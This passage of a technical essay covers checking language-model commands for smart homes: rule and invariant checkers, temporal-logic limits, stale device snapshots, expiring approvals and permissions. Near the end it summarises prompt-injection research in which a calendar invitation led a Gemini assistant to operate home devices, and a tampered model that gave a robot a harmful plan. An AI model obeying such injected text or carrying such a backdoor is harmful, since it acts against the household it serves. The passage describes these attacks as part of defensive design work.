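| Feel of the airflow | 5 |
| Pollution and humidity thresholds | 1 |

AirAgent's plans met the testers' criteria 94.9% of the time, compared with 40% for a competitor's model. Midea tested its own system with its own rubric, and the paper doesn't give the number of test cases or the score a plan needed to pass. A plan that sets a temperature in fan-only mode loses 5 points for the contradiction and perhaps 5 more for the temperature, so it could still score 90. The competitor's model may also have lost points for conventions it had no reason to follow, such as an interval of one to three hours for each air treatment.

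Men and colleagues say they give results with and without a post-processing module, but they report only one pass rate, so readers cannot tell what the language model got right from what the module corrected. The 92.5% accuracy stated in the abstract does not appear in the results.

Their breakdown of errors is more informative. Four of the 25 scoring rules accounted for 68.3% of all deductions:

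| Rule | Share of deductions | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Sterilisation | 23.2% | off although someone had a respiratory illness |
| Basic plan | 20.9% | a temperature in fan-only mode, or cooling when the room needed heat |
| Mode | 12.1% | ordinary heating for someone very sensitive to cold |
| Feel of the airflow | 12.1% | "no-wind" outside cooling mode |

If these shares are measured in points, contradictory plans were probably more common than missed sterilisation, because a plan loses at most 5 points for a contradiction but 10 for a missed sterilisation.

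A schema with a separate form for each mode would block two of these errors: setting a temperature in fan-only mode and using "no-wind" outside cooling mode. It would not stop the model from cooling a cold room, since cooling is a valid mode. Ordinary code could handle much of the sterilisation problem, because AirAgent already stores each person's illness as a tag and the rubric specifies when sterilisation should be on.

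### Three kinds of rule

Rules about combinations differ in how much a checker has to know:

| Kind of rule | Example | Usual notation | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one device | no setpoint in fan-only mode | conditional schema or state machine | the command, and sometimes the current mode |
| Across devices | the exhaust fan runs whenever the gas oven is on | logical invariant | the command and a snapshot of the home |
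| Over time | the compressor rests for three minutes between runs | temporal-logic formula | the command and a record of past events |

A device's descriptor can hold only rules of the first kind, because it contains no information about other devices or earlier events.

### Rules across devices

An invariant is a statement that must be true in every state of the home. For example, "if the heater is on, the window is closed" mainly saves energy, while "if the gas oven is on, the exhaust fan is on" protects people from combustion fumes.

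Suppose the gas oven and the fan are both on, and someone says, "Turn off the kitchen fan, it's too loud." The model writes a correct command for the fan, and the fan's descriptor permits it. A checker for the invariant then works as follows:

1. It rewrites "if A, then B" as "not A, or B". The rule becomes "the oven is off, or the fan is on".
2. It copies the snapshot and applies the command to the copy. The oven is still on and the fan is now off.
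3. It evaluates the two halves of the rule. "The oven is off" is false, and so is "the fan is on".
4. Both halves are false, so it rejects the command and returns the rule as the reason.

The assistant can then offer to turn off both. It has to turn off the oven first, because turning off the fan first would break the rule until the oven is off too. The checker should therefore test the state after every command in a plan, not just the last.

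A system could also repair the problem itself, but the repair can break a different rule. *Knox* (Menezes, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in an earlier system, APEX. Suppose the air conditioner may run only with the windows closed, and the windows must be open while someone cleans with bleach. If someone asks for the air conditioner during cleaning, APEX would close the windows and trap the fumes, because it treats the two rules independently.

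### Checking automations before they run

Many homes also have stored automations, which run at a set time or when a sensor reading changes. An automation that is sensible alone can be harmful alongside others, and an assistant that creates automations on request adds more combinations.

Researchers studied this problem before language models controlled homes. Celik, McDaniel and Tan (2018), in *Soteria*, converted the source code of SmartThings apps into state machines and ran a model checker, a program that searches the reachable states for one that breaks a rule. They wrote 35 rules, including that the heater and the air conditioner must not run together and that windows must not be open while the heater is on. Of 65 apps, nine broke at least one rule when checked alone. Three groups, containing 17 apps in total, broke 11 rules when the apps in each group were checked together.

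In one example, two safety apps control the same water valve. The first opens the valve to feed the sprinklers when it detects a fire. The second closes the valve when it detects water on the floor, which shuts off the sprinklers.

Not every violation was a mistake. One SmartThings user told the researchers that he used a flood sensor in reverse, to alert him when his Christmas tree had run out of water.

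*IOTGUARD* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) moved the check to the moment of action. Its software adds code to each app that requests permission from a policy service before the app operates a device. The service blocked all 12 violations in a set of deliberately flawed apps and added about 90 milliseconds to an action. But blocking can also cause harm. For example, a rule that keeps the front door locked during a holiday would keep out a security guard the owner had arranged to let in. When two rules conflict, as with the sprinklers and the leak detector, the user has to decide which action to block.

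#### When two routines overlap

*A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification* (2022) describes HomeGuard, a tool that analyses automation rules in pairs. Menezes and colleagues show why checking pairs is not enough. In their example, a porch light or a floodlight must be on whenever the outdoor camera is on. One routine turns on the camera and the porch light, another turns off the porch light at 1 a.m., and a third turns off the floodlight when nothing moves for ten minutes. Any two of these routines can leave a light on, but all three together leave the camera on with both lights off.

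Timing matters as well. Suppose a home has these two routines:

- "Dinner" turns on the exhaust fan, then the gas oven.
- "Goodnight" turns off the gas oven, then the exhaust fan.

Each of the two command sequences follows the ventilation rule when it runs alone. If they overlap, the hub can run their four commands in six orders, four of which leave the oven on and the fan off.

Knox finds the problem without trying every order. If the routines set a device to different values, or haven't set it, Knox assumes the value that is worse for the rule. Here the routines set both devices differently, so Knox assumes that the oven is on and the fan is off, finds that the rule fails, and reports the commands responsible. Five routines of four commands each can run in about 306 billion orders, but Knox's basic method needs to examine only 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations of how far each routine has run.

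Menezes and colleagues prove that their method misses no violation, though it raises some false alarms. The proof assumes that devices never fail and that only commands change a device's state, but in a real kitchen someone can switch off the fan by hand.

#### Connections that the rules don't mention

Some conflicts depend on physical facts. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum that sets off a hallway motion sensor. One automation treats the motion as a sign that somebody is home, and another then unlocks the front door. None of the automations includes a link between the vacuum and the lock.

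Marghalani and colleagues simulated 70 apartments with 203 automation rules, 88 of which were involved in a conflict. They compared a language model given only the text of the rules with the same model given the text and a graph of the home. The graph records where each device is and what it affects, such as the vacuum's effect on the sensor. They also reimplemented an older formal checker, IoTC².

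| Method | Conflicting rules found | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| IoTC² | 43% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rule text only | 48% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the graph | 80% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the graph and seven examples | 90% | 100% |

IoTC² detects only direct contradictions, such as one rule that turns a heater on while another turns it off. These made up 43% of the conflicts. The perfect precision in the last row is probably optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose four of the seven examples to correct false alarms from their first run on the same 203 rules.

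The model is also from 2025, and a newer one might infer more of the missing connections. But no model can determine from the text of the rules alone that a particular camera draws its power from a particular smart plug, which is another of their examples, so somebody has to record that connection. Marghalani and colleagues suggest using a formal checker, which gives the same answer every time, for direct contradictions and keeping the language model for conflicts that depend on physical effects.

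### Rules over time

Suppose the bedroom unit's compressor must rest for at least three minutes between runs. At 22:10 someone turns the cooling off, and at 22:11 another person asks for it again. The second command has the right format, suits the unit's current state and breaks no rule about other devices. It is wrong only because the compressor stopped a minute earlier. Knox's rule language can't express the rest requirement because it cannot represent time.

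Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking language-model agents, gives the example G(*tool_call* ⇒ X *verify_output*), which requires a check immediately after every tool call. In a home, a similar formula could require the assistant to read back a device's state after each command.

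With one-minute steps, and with *stop* marking the first minute in which the compressor is off, the resting rule is:

G(*stop* ⇒ ¬*run* ∧ X ¬*run* ∧ XX ¬*run*)

The formula means that whenever the compressor stops, it stays off for that minute and the next two. Software can turn such a formula into an automaton like the one for constrained decoding, except that it reads events instead of characters. *LogicGuard* (2025) uses this method to check each step of a language-model agent in simulated household tasks and in the game Minecraft. For a single resting rule, a developer can get the same result by storing the time of the last stop and holding any start command until three minutes have passed.

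A maximum running time needs a timer as well as a validator. If the air conditioner may sterilise for at most 30 minutes, the formula is G(*start* ⇒ F≤30 *off*), where F≤30 means "at some point within 30 minutes". A validator can enforce the compressor's rest by blocking a command, but it can't enforce this limit that way, because the violation happens when no command arrives. The timer has to send the "off" command, and it should preferably run in the appliance, where it still works if the assistant crashes or loses its connection.

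### How much checking helps

*PowerLens* (2026) measured the effect of such rules on a language model that chooses power settings for a phone. The problem is similar to the one with home devices. Turning off location services, for example, saves energy while someone reads indoors but causes trouble while they navigate. Adding a rule checker reduced the share of the model's plans that broke a safety rule from 17.0% to 0.59%, and the remaining violations came from combinations that the rules did not cover.

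The researchers also tried to provoke violations, for example by instructing the model to disable all services whatever the consequences. Without checks, this raised the violation rate to 24.5%. Rules that always apply reduced it to 7.9%, so a checker with only those rules would have missed about a third of the violations. Adding rules that depend on what the user is doing reduced the rate to 1.6%.

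In most homes, nobody can write a temporal-logic formula. *VeriPlan* (2025) lets users state rules in plain language, and a language model fits each one into a template, such as "A before B" or "A and B never together". A model checker then tests the language model's plan against these rules. The check is exact, but the language model can mistranslate a rule. If it turns "at least three minutes" into "at most three minutes", the checker will enforce the wrong rule, so the system should show the user the translated version.

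### Incomplete rules

The usual objection to all these methods is that nobody can foresee every dangerous combination. For example, none of Soteria's 30 device-specific rules covers ventilation for a gas oven. *SafeMind* (2025), a safety test for language-model agents that act in physical settings, calls direct checking with fixed rules infeasible because open-ended requests cannot be translated reliably into logic. It uses GPT-4 as a judge instead.

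For household commands, the translation problem is smaller than this suggests, because the validator checks the command, which already has a fixed structure, and doesn't need to interpret the request. But the objection holds for hazards that no device record contains. If someone says, "I've hung wet towels over the heater, turn it up to full," the command is valid and no rule covers towels. A second language model that reads the request might notice the danger or miss it. It is most useful as an extra check that can refuse a command but can't overrule a fixed rule.

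Software can also help write the rules. *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals* (2025) uses a language model to turn a manual into a formal model of the appliance. Automatic checks then look for faults such as a step that changes nothing or a setting that no action can reach. Like the earlier checks on ontologies, these would miss a wrongly copied number.

Rules can also come from regulations. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) derives temporal-logic rules from official standards, including a European one for connected consumer devices, and uses them to build test tasks. Human reviewers accepted 70.6% of the candidates, so someone who understands the hazard still needs to review such generated material. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) automates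 part of that review by comparing each new formula with an existing set of safety rules and returning any error to the model. This catches a formula that contradicts a known rule, but not a hazard missing from both the formula and the rule set.

*From Ideal to Real* (2026) uses simulation to look for gaps. A language model plays a resident and decides what to switch on or off, given the time, the sensor readings and the state of each device. Developers can then see whether ordinary behaviour puts the home in a state that breaks a policy, such as a room outside its temperature range while people are asleep.

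A system could also learn rules from a household's own records, but these show what people usually do, which may not be safe. If a family always cooks with the exhaust fan off, a program that learns from their habits could treat running the fan while cooking as an anomaly.

Incompleteness is a much smaller problem within one device than across a home. The bedroom unit has only 156 sensible combinations of mode, setpoint and fan speed, so a developer can list them and block everything else. Menezes and colleagues calculate that a home with 30 devices that have four states each has more than 10¹⁸ possible states. Nobody can list all the acceptable states of such a home, so the rules have to name the unacceptable ones. It makes sense to start with equipment that can injure someone, such as gas appliances, heaters and water valves.

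## Snapshots of device state and what happens when they are out of date

A rule that spans several devices is reliable only if the snapshot it uses is accurate. In the earlier kitchen example, the checker found a running gas oven in the snapshot and blocked the command to turn off the exhaust fan. If someone switches the fan off at the wall and the snapshot still lists it as on, the checker will accept a command to light the oven. DS-IA, the two-stage system from Jin and colleagues, also needs an up-to-date snapshot to determine what a home can do.

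### Building the snapshot

A program can collect a device's state by polling or by subscription. With polling, it requests the values at intervals. Google's *Read Transaction*, a guide to Matter for developers, describes how the controller sends a list of attributes and the device returns a report. If a system polls once a minute, its readings are 30 seconds old on average.

With a subscription, the controller sends one request and the device keeps reporting. The two agree on a minimum and a maximum interval between reports. The device first sends all the requested values, then reports changes as they happen, but no more often than the minimum interval allows. If nothing changes during the maximum interval, it sends an empty report to show that it is still connected. If that report does not arrive, the subscription ends.

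Until then, the controller can't tell whether a silent device has nothing new to report or has stopped working. If the maximum interval is ten minutes and the bedroom air conditioner loses power one minute after a report, the snapshot will show it running for another nine minutes. According to Silicon Labs' *Matter Intermittently Connected Devices (ICD)*, the delay can be longer for battery-powered devices, which sleep to save energy and may choose a maximum interval longer than the controller requested, up to the length of their own idle period. Many safety rules depend on window and door sensors, which often run on batteries.

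The program then merges the values into one record. They arrive at different times, so each needs its own timestamp:

```json
{
  "assembled_at": "22:10:00",
  "bedroom_ac": {
    "mode": {"value": "fan_only", "read_at": "22:09:58"},
    "room_temp_c": {"value": 28, "read_at": "22:09:30"}
  },
  "bedroom_window": {
    "status": "no_answer",
    "open": {"value": null, "last_value": false,
             "last_read_at": "21:14:05"}
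  }
}
```

The window sensor last responded 56 minutes ago. If the program copied the old value without its timestamp, the window would appear closed. If it dropped the sensor from the record, the model might act as if the home had no window sensor. With an explicit "no answer" in the record, a rule that requires the window to be closed can block the command and return the reason.

Even when every device responds, a merged snapshot can show a combination of states that never existed. Suppose the program reads the exhaust fan while it is on. Someone then turns the fan off and lights the gas oven before the program reads the oven. The snapshot shows both devices on, which would be safe, but the fan has been off the whole time the oven has been on. To check a rule about two devices, the program can read the first device again after the second and start over if the first value has changed.

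### The whole home or a query

A developer can put the whole snapshot in the prompt or give the model a function for looking up what it needs. Including the whole snapshot saves a lookup step but uses more of the prompt. In Home Assistant, the default limit for a locally run model is 8,192 tokens, which has to cover the devices the user makes available to it. In the forum post *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, one user reported that 397 devices and sensors filled a limit of that size, and that the assistant worked well after the number was cut to 94.

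Home Assistant now lists the devices and their rooms in the prompt and has the model call a function to get current values. A reply in the forum thread *LLM Static Context* gives speed as the reason. The server that runs the model can reuse its earlier work on an unchanged prompt, but one new brightness value forces it to reprocess everything that follows. However, the model may not call the function. The user who started the thread wanted a light 20% brighter and got more or less random results, because the prompt did not contain the current brightness and the model had not looked it up.

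*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a simulated home where they had to look up everything. For most tasks, an attempt counted as successful only if the model had first listed the devices in the right room, which ruled out lucky guesses. In a real assistant, ordinary code can enforce a similar rule. Before accepting a command, the code checks that the latest reading of that device is no more than a few seconds old, and takes a new one if necessary. This works whether the model received the state in the prompt or through a query.

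### How quickly a reading goes out of date

Even a fresh reading can become out of date while the model writes the command, a person confirms it or the network delivers it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which a program checks a condition and then acts as if it still holds after it has changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in language-model agents that handle banking, messages, travel and office work. In 56 of 66 tasks, a later step relied on something the agent had read earlier.

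Lilienthal and Hong's most effective remedy was to combine the check and the action in one function. This cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to process the first result before making the second call. An oven function could likewise check the exhaust fan immediately before lighting the burner. The method works only for pairs of steps that the developer has identified, and the study's automatic detector found at most a quarter of the vulnerable tasks. Together, the study's defences reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence only from 12% to 8%.

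A simple formula estimates the risk from a given delay. If a state changes at random λ times an hour and the snapshot is τ hours old, the chance of at least one change since the snapshot is

*P* = 1 − exp(−λτ)

This follows from dividing the period into *n* short slices. The chance of no change in one slice is about 1 − λτ/*n*, so the chance of no change in the whole period is (1 − λτ/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λτ) as *n* grows.

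A change can also be undone. For a device that is only ever on or off and switches at the same random rate, the chance that it is now in the opposite state is (1 − exp(−2λτ))/2. With six changes an hour, the two formulas give:

| Age of the snapshot | At least one change | Now in the opposite state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 30 seconds | 5% | 5% |
| 2 minutes | 18% | 16% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 43% |
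| 1 hour | 99.8% | 50% |

After an hour, the snapshot is no better than a coin toss.

Both formulas assume that the rate is constant and that changes are independent of each other and of the request. People do not behave like this. A bedroom air conditioner may run untouched all afternoon and then be adjusted five times at bedtime, when someone is also likely to speak to the assistant. An average over the whole day would underestimate the risk at that moment. The rate should also count only changes that matter to the command, since a temperature reading that moves from 28.0 to 28.1 °C rarely affects anything.

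### Why "toggle" is riskier than "off"

Some commands have the same result whatever the previous state was. Suppose the snapshot shows a lamp as on, but somebody has just turned it off. An "off" command leaves it off, while "toggle", which reverses the current state, turns it on.

Requests for relative temperature changes cause a similar problem. Suppose someone says, "Two degrees warmer," when the snapshot shows the heating set to 20 °C, but another person in the same cold room has since raised it to 23 °C. If the software adds 2 to the old value, it sends 22 °C and lowers the setting. Matter also has a command that raises or lowers the setpoint from its present value, which would give 25 °C, perhaps more than either person wanted. A request for 24 °C sets the heating to 24 °C whatever the current setting is.

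The difference also matters when a reply gets lost and the software sends the command again. A second "off" changes nothing, but a second "toggle" undoes the first, and a second "two degrees warmer" adds another two degrees. Programmers call a command *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Home Assistant lets developers label each function as idempotent or not, and treats unlabeled functions as not idempotent.

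A developer can therefore leave "toggle" out of the model's functions. For a relative request, ordinary code can read the current setting, add the requested change and send the result as a fixed value. The setting could still change between that reading and the command's arrival, but that gap lasts milliseconds or seconds instead of minutes.

### Slow answers and scheduled commands

SimuHome's simulated devices follow the Matter standard, and their effects build up over time, so an air conditioner cools a room gradually. Seo and colleagues ran 18 models through 600 episodes, each with one request in one home. Half the requests were possible. These are results for two of the models on possible requests, with the average time per episode:

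| Request | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit ("set the fan to 50%") | 84%, 23 s | 86%, 79 s |
| Indirect ("it feels sticky in here") | 44%, 24 s | 80%, 109 s |
| At a set time | 50%, 27 s | 60%, 121 s |
| When another device finishes | 46%, 29 s | 72%, 135 s |
| Timing several devices together | 34%, 30 s | 56%, 113 s |

GPT-5.1 was more accurate because it reasoned at length before acting, but this also gave the home more time to change. At six changes an hour, a reading from the start of a 29-second episode has about a 5% chance of being out of date by the end, compared with 20% for a 135-second episode. Most readings are more recent, because the model takes them throughout the episode. Both models date from 2025, so a developer should measure the delay of the current model.

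Of GPT-4.1's 28 failures on possible indirect requests, 71% were device-control errors, such as choosing the wrong device or changing a fan's speed before turning it on. Some of these failures occurred because GPT-4.1 often made lights fade over two or three seconds, but the simulator measured the brightness immediately. With a three-second wait, its success rate rose from 44% to 62%.

Models often recovered from their mistakes on explicit requests. In more than 40% of the successful episodes that Seo and colleagues examined, the model's first call was invalid and it used the error message to correct itself.

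SimuHome's scheduling function takes a start time and a list of commands and confirms only that it has stored them. It doesn't check whether the commands will work, and if one fails at the scheduled time, the model receives no error message. Seo and colleagues designed it this way because conditions in a real home can change between scheduling and execution.

They then tested whether GPT-4.1 could find its own scheduling errors. In one test, the simulator woke the model every five minutes until the scheduled time, so that it could inspect the schedule and the home. After the commands had run, the simulator prompted it to check the result, without reporting whether they had worked. In another test, the model received an explicit notice if a device was not in the expected state:

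| Type of schedule | Failures | Repaired by self-review | Repaired after a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a set time | 25 | 2 (8.0%) | 15 (60.0%) |
| When another device finishes | 27 | 5 (18.5%) | 15 (55.6%) |
| Timing several devices together | 33 | 0 (0.0%) | 22 (66.7%) |

Seo and colleagues call the notice unrealistic because it depends on a simulator that already has the right answer. A real scheduler can still provide part of it. It can receive a device's error message, read the device's state after a command and call the model again if the state doesn't match the command. This would detect a fan that never started, but not one that started an hour late because the model miscalculated the time, since the scheduler has only the model's time to check against. Device-control errors made up 40% of GPT-4.1's failures on possible scheduling requests, and errors about time another 25%.

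The scheduler can also check more in advance than SimuHome's does. A command that names a missing device or a setpoint of 35 °C will almost certainly still be invalid tomorrow, so the validator can reject it when the model submits the schedule. Just before sending each command, the scheduler repeats the checks that depend on the current state. Seo and colleagues suggest first running the whole plan in a fast-forwarded simulation of the home, but they did not test this. The simulation could find a conflict between two scheduled commands, but it could not predict that someone will later open a window.

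The user's information can also be out of date. In some episodes, the user had the wrong time. For example, a user who thought it was 6 p.m. might ask for the kitchen light to come on in five minutes, at 6:05, when the clock showed a different time. The correct response was to point out the conflict. GPT-4.1 did this in 12% of these episodes, and GPT-5.1 in all of them.

### Approvals that expire

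Many systems have a second model or a person approve a command, and that approval can also go out of date. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often this happens in five simulated computer systems, including a wireless sensor network and a service that assigns jobs to servers. The study reapplied the same fixed rule to each proposed action in a later recorded state. Eight simulation steps later, the verdict had changed in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases, depending on the system. A step represents a different length of time in each simulator.

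A snapshot's age alone was a poor guide to whether it was out of date. In two of the systems, the share was already close to 48% after one step and hardly grew after that. In another, it roughly doubled, from about 16% after one step to 33% after eight. A single expiry time for every command would therefore be too long for some and needlessly short for others.

Shraga and colleagues' remedy, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, calculates a separate lifetime for each approval:

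lifetime = distance from the limit / recent change per step

The program also caps the result so that a value that happens to be steady doesn't produce an unlimited approval. For example, a rule in a home might allow a ventilation system to run only while the nursery is at 18 °C or above. If the nursery is at 20 °C and its temperature has recently changed by 0.25 °C a minute, the approval lasts 2 / 0.25 = 8 minutes. At 1 °C a minute, it lasts 2 minutes. The time runs from the sensor reading rather than from the approval, so any delay in approving the command uses up part of it.

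Without the shield, between 3.4% and 24.7% of originally correct approvals were no longer valid after eight steps, compared with 0% to 1.8% with it. In the sensor network, the shield did not lower the system's average performance score of −960, whereas a fixed time limit lowered it to −1,200 because it blocked too many useful actions.

The method works well only if recent changes predict the next ones. It uses a running average in which the latest change counts for 10%. If someone opens a window and the nursery cools by 1 °C in the next minute, the average rises only from 0.25 to 0.325 °C per minute. The formula then gives about three minutes for the remaining degree, although the room could reach the limit in one.

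The main experiment also used an exact rule, not a language model, to approve actions. In a separate test on the sensor network, four small or inexpensive language models approved actions, and 11.5% to 36.8% of those actions were invalid eight steps later. Some were already invalid when approved, so the figures include mistaken approvals as well as approvals that went out of date.

When an approval expires, the system needs a fallback. Shraga and colleagues warn that doing nothing is not necessarily safe. If the expired approval was for turning off a heater, the heater stays on.

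### Conditions that travel with the command

A command can also carry the facts on which it depends, so that software further along the path can check them again. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, built such a system for factories. Applied to the bedroom unit, a command might look like this:

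```json
{
  "id": "c-1047",
  "device": "bedroom_ac",
  "action": "set",
  "parameters": {"mode": "cool", "setpoint_c": 24},
  "decided_at": "22:10:05",
  "expires_at": "22:10:15",
  "only_if": {"bedroom_window.open": false},
  "expected_version": 318
}
```

The identifier prevents a repeated message from running twice. The expiry time limits the command's age. `only_if` is a precondition that must still be true when the command runs. The version number comes from a counter that increases whenever the unit's state changes. If someone adjusts the unit after the snapshot, the counter moves to 319 and the command no longer matches.

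In D'Agati and colleagues' main example, a language model decides to restart a conveyor belt. Before the command arrives, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still well formed, but it would start the belt while someone may be working on it.

The researchers put a checking program between the model and the controller that runs the line. The program had a copy of the line's state and rejected any command whose conditions were no longer true in that copy. They then paused the line up to 200 milliseconds after submitting each command. In other trials, they paused it and quickly resumed it. They compared three ways for the controller to treat the commands that the checking program had let through:

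| Check in the controller itself | Ran while the line was paused | Ran after a pause that had already ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| The line must be running | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| The version must be unchanged | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The checking program could not prevent the 567 failures because its copy of the state was always slightly out of date. A faster program would shorten the delay but not eliminate it. The controller has the current state and can check a condition and act on it in the same program cycle. D'Agati and colleagues therefore recommend placing the last check in the component that owns the state.

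The rate of about one in two depends on when the researchers paused the line, so it is not an estimate for a real factory. The timing of the pauses that the checking program missed is more informative. With all the components on one server, the program missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. Over a long-distance connection, it missed at least half of those made 160 to 200 milliseconds after submission, and 200 was the longest delay tested. All the controllers were software, with no physical belt attached.

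The second and third rows of the table differ only when the line has paused and restarted. The simple condition is true because the line is running again, but the operator may have cleared a jam or changed a part during the pause. In a home, the same thing happens when someone opens and closes an oven door while a command to start the oven is waiting. The designer has to decide whether the command should still run.

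#### Which changes should cancel a command

Version numbers can also block commands that are still valid. With one counter for the whole system, any sensor update cancels every waiting command. In D'Agati and colleagues' tests, a single counter cancelled 12% of valid commands at 20 unrelated updates a second and 64% at 100. A counter that covered only the values the command depended on cancelled none.

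This narrower counter is still too sensitive for a reading that changes constantly. One command required a pressure to stay below a limit. The pressure never reached the limit, but it changed with almost every report, so the system cancelled 37% of the commands. The solution was a counter that increases only when the condition becomes true or false. For a rule such as "the nursery is at 18 °C or above", a change from 20.1 to 20.2 °C would not increase the counter.

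The share of cancelled commands approximately follows the earlier formula, where λ is the rate at which the counter increases and τ is the delay between the two checks. Its predictions were within 7 percentage points of the measurements on most of the test hardware and within 13 on two small circuit boards.

Stop commands need different treatment. Refusing a command when in doubt is sensible for starting a conveyor or an oven, but refusing a stop command could leave a dangerous machine running. D'Agati and colleagues' system therefore sends stop commands without checking their age or conditions. A stop also cancels earlier commands for the same machine. When the researchers sent a stop while a restart was waiting, 238 of 330 restarts still went out without this rule, and none did with it.

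#### What these checks leave open

- A missing condition. If the model leaves out the condition that the line must be running, the checking program has nothing to check, and in the tests it released every such command. An operator can add mandatory conditions for each type of action.
- An unreported change. If someone switches off a fan at the wall and no sensor registers it, neither the snapshot nor the version number changes.
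- A state with several owners. The bedroom unit can check its own version, but it doesn't control the window, which someone can open just after the last check.
- Clocks that disagree. An expiry time of ten seconds is useless if the two devices' clocks are a minute apart. A limit shorter than the network delay blocks every command.
- A version number that repeats. The researchers' program for one controller restarted its counter at zero after a reboot, and also after about 327 seconds of running. An old command could then match by accident.

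The longer a home's commands wait, the more it needs these safeguards. D'Agati and colleagues examined a log from a real workshop and found that the situation changed within one minute for fewer than 1% of decisions, except when the decision came just as a machine became free. When decisions waited an hour, the situation changed for 5% to 43% of them. A lamp that responds within two seconds hardly needs a version number, but an oven command that waits for a reply from someone's phone needs an expiry time and a new check.

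Matter offers part of this. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's source code lets a program attach a data version when it changes an attribute. Matter also has timed commands, which expire after a short time limit. The Matter Handbook's *Interaction Model* explains that they stop an attacker from recording an "open lock" message and replaying it later, and recommends them only for critical operations because they need extra messages. Some locks require them. In the forum thread *Can not send command to lock/unlock a door lock*, a user's command failed until he added a limit of 1,000 milliseconds. The time starts when the controller begins to send the command, so a timed command will still unlock the door if the model decided to unlock it ten minutes earlier.

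### Confirming what happened

A command that passes every check may still have no effect. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026), a design for controlling software and hardware releases, distinguishes permission to act from the action, the observed outcome and an acceptable outcome. D'Agati and colleagues' system records a command as having an "unknown effect" until the machine or its controller reports back. An assistant should likewise say that it has sent the command but has no confirmation yet.

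For the bedroom unit, software can look for confirmation at three points:

| Evidence | Available after | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The unit accepts the command | under a second | it stored 24 °C but is still in fan-only mode |
| The unit reports cooling mode and 24 °C | a few seconds | the compressor is broken |
| The room temperature falls | several minutes | the sensor is faulty, or someone opened a window on a cool night |

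The software has to wait long enough before each reading. As with GPT-4.1's fading lights, checking too early produces a false report of failure, and an assistant that then repeats the command may make things worse. If the room is still at 28 °C after 30 seconds, lowering the setpoint to 18 °C will not cool it any faster and will leave it too cold later.

None of the methods in this section can detect a faulty sensor, because they compare one record with another and the sensor supplies both. If the bedroom sensor is stuck at 28 °C, its readings are recent, its version number matches, and the check for "warmer than 26 °C" keeps passing while the room cools to 18 °C. A subscription doesn't help either, because a stuck sensor and a steady room both produce empty reports.

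To find the fault, the software needs evidence from another source. If the unit's electricity use shows that the compressor has been running for half an hour and the temperature reading has not changed, either the sensor or the cooling has failed. A second thermometer in the room would show which one.

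## Which devices the model may operate and when a person must confirm

A command to unlock the front door can pass every check described so far even if the assistant has no right to open the door. The lock may support the action, the snapshot may correctly show the door as locked, and the command may be recent. A *permission* is a rule about who may have a device do something. The household or the platform sets permissions, which can differ between people using the same lock, whereas the lock's capabilities come from the manufacturer and are the same in every home that has it.

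### Whose wish a command carries out

Suppose that the model writes this command:

```json
{"device": "front_door", "action": "unlock", "parameters": {}}
```

Checking an unlock command against the schema, the descriptor or the snapshot gives the same result whoever spoke the request, because the command is identical. The owner may have asked from the kitchen, or a stranger may have shouted through an open window. In *Why does a smart lock need a PIN in Google Home?* the lock maker Tedee describes a third case, where a caller speaks the request into an answering machine and the smart speaker beside it picks up the message.

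A field such as `requested_by` does not establish who gave a command if the model fills it in, because the model can only copy a name from the text it has. Ordinary software has to attach the name to the command, using a source outside the model such as the logged-in account or a voice match.

A request to operate a device may come from someone outside the conversation. Many assistants also read e-mails, calendar entries and web pages, which enter the prompt alongside the user's request. A model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those that someone else wrote into these texts, a problem called prompt injection. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) that text in a calendar invitation could lead Google's Gemini assistant to operate devices in a home. Google responded with several defences, including software that detects such text and a requirement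 that the user confirm sensitive actions. The model itself can also be compromised. Van Wonderen (2026) reports in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* that researchers altered a language model so that it gave a robot a harmful plan instead of the requested one.

A designer can limit the damage from instructions hidden in outside text by withholding device functions while the model reads it. For example, one call to the model can summarise an e-mail and a separate call can control the lights. Home Assistant supports this design because it builds a new list of functions for each request and lets developers vary the list by the assistant or device that made the request. The summary can still carry an instruction from the e-mail into the next call, so the software should mark the summary as outside text and require confirmation for any risky command that follows.

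### Limits that ordinary software can enforce

The simplest limit is an exposure list, which names the devices the model can reach. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that Assist, the platform's voice assistant, has one so that nobody unintentionally operates a lock or garage door by voice. If the front door is not on the list, the model has no function for it. A validator that uses the same list will reject the command if the model writes it anyway.

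A list of permitted devices can fail to cover everything the model is able to operate. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents*, the platform turns an exposed script, a stored series of actions, into a function the model can call directly. A "welcome home" script that unlocks the door could therefore let the model open a lock that is not on the list, so the user has to check what each exposed script does.

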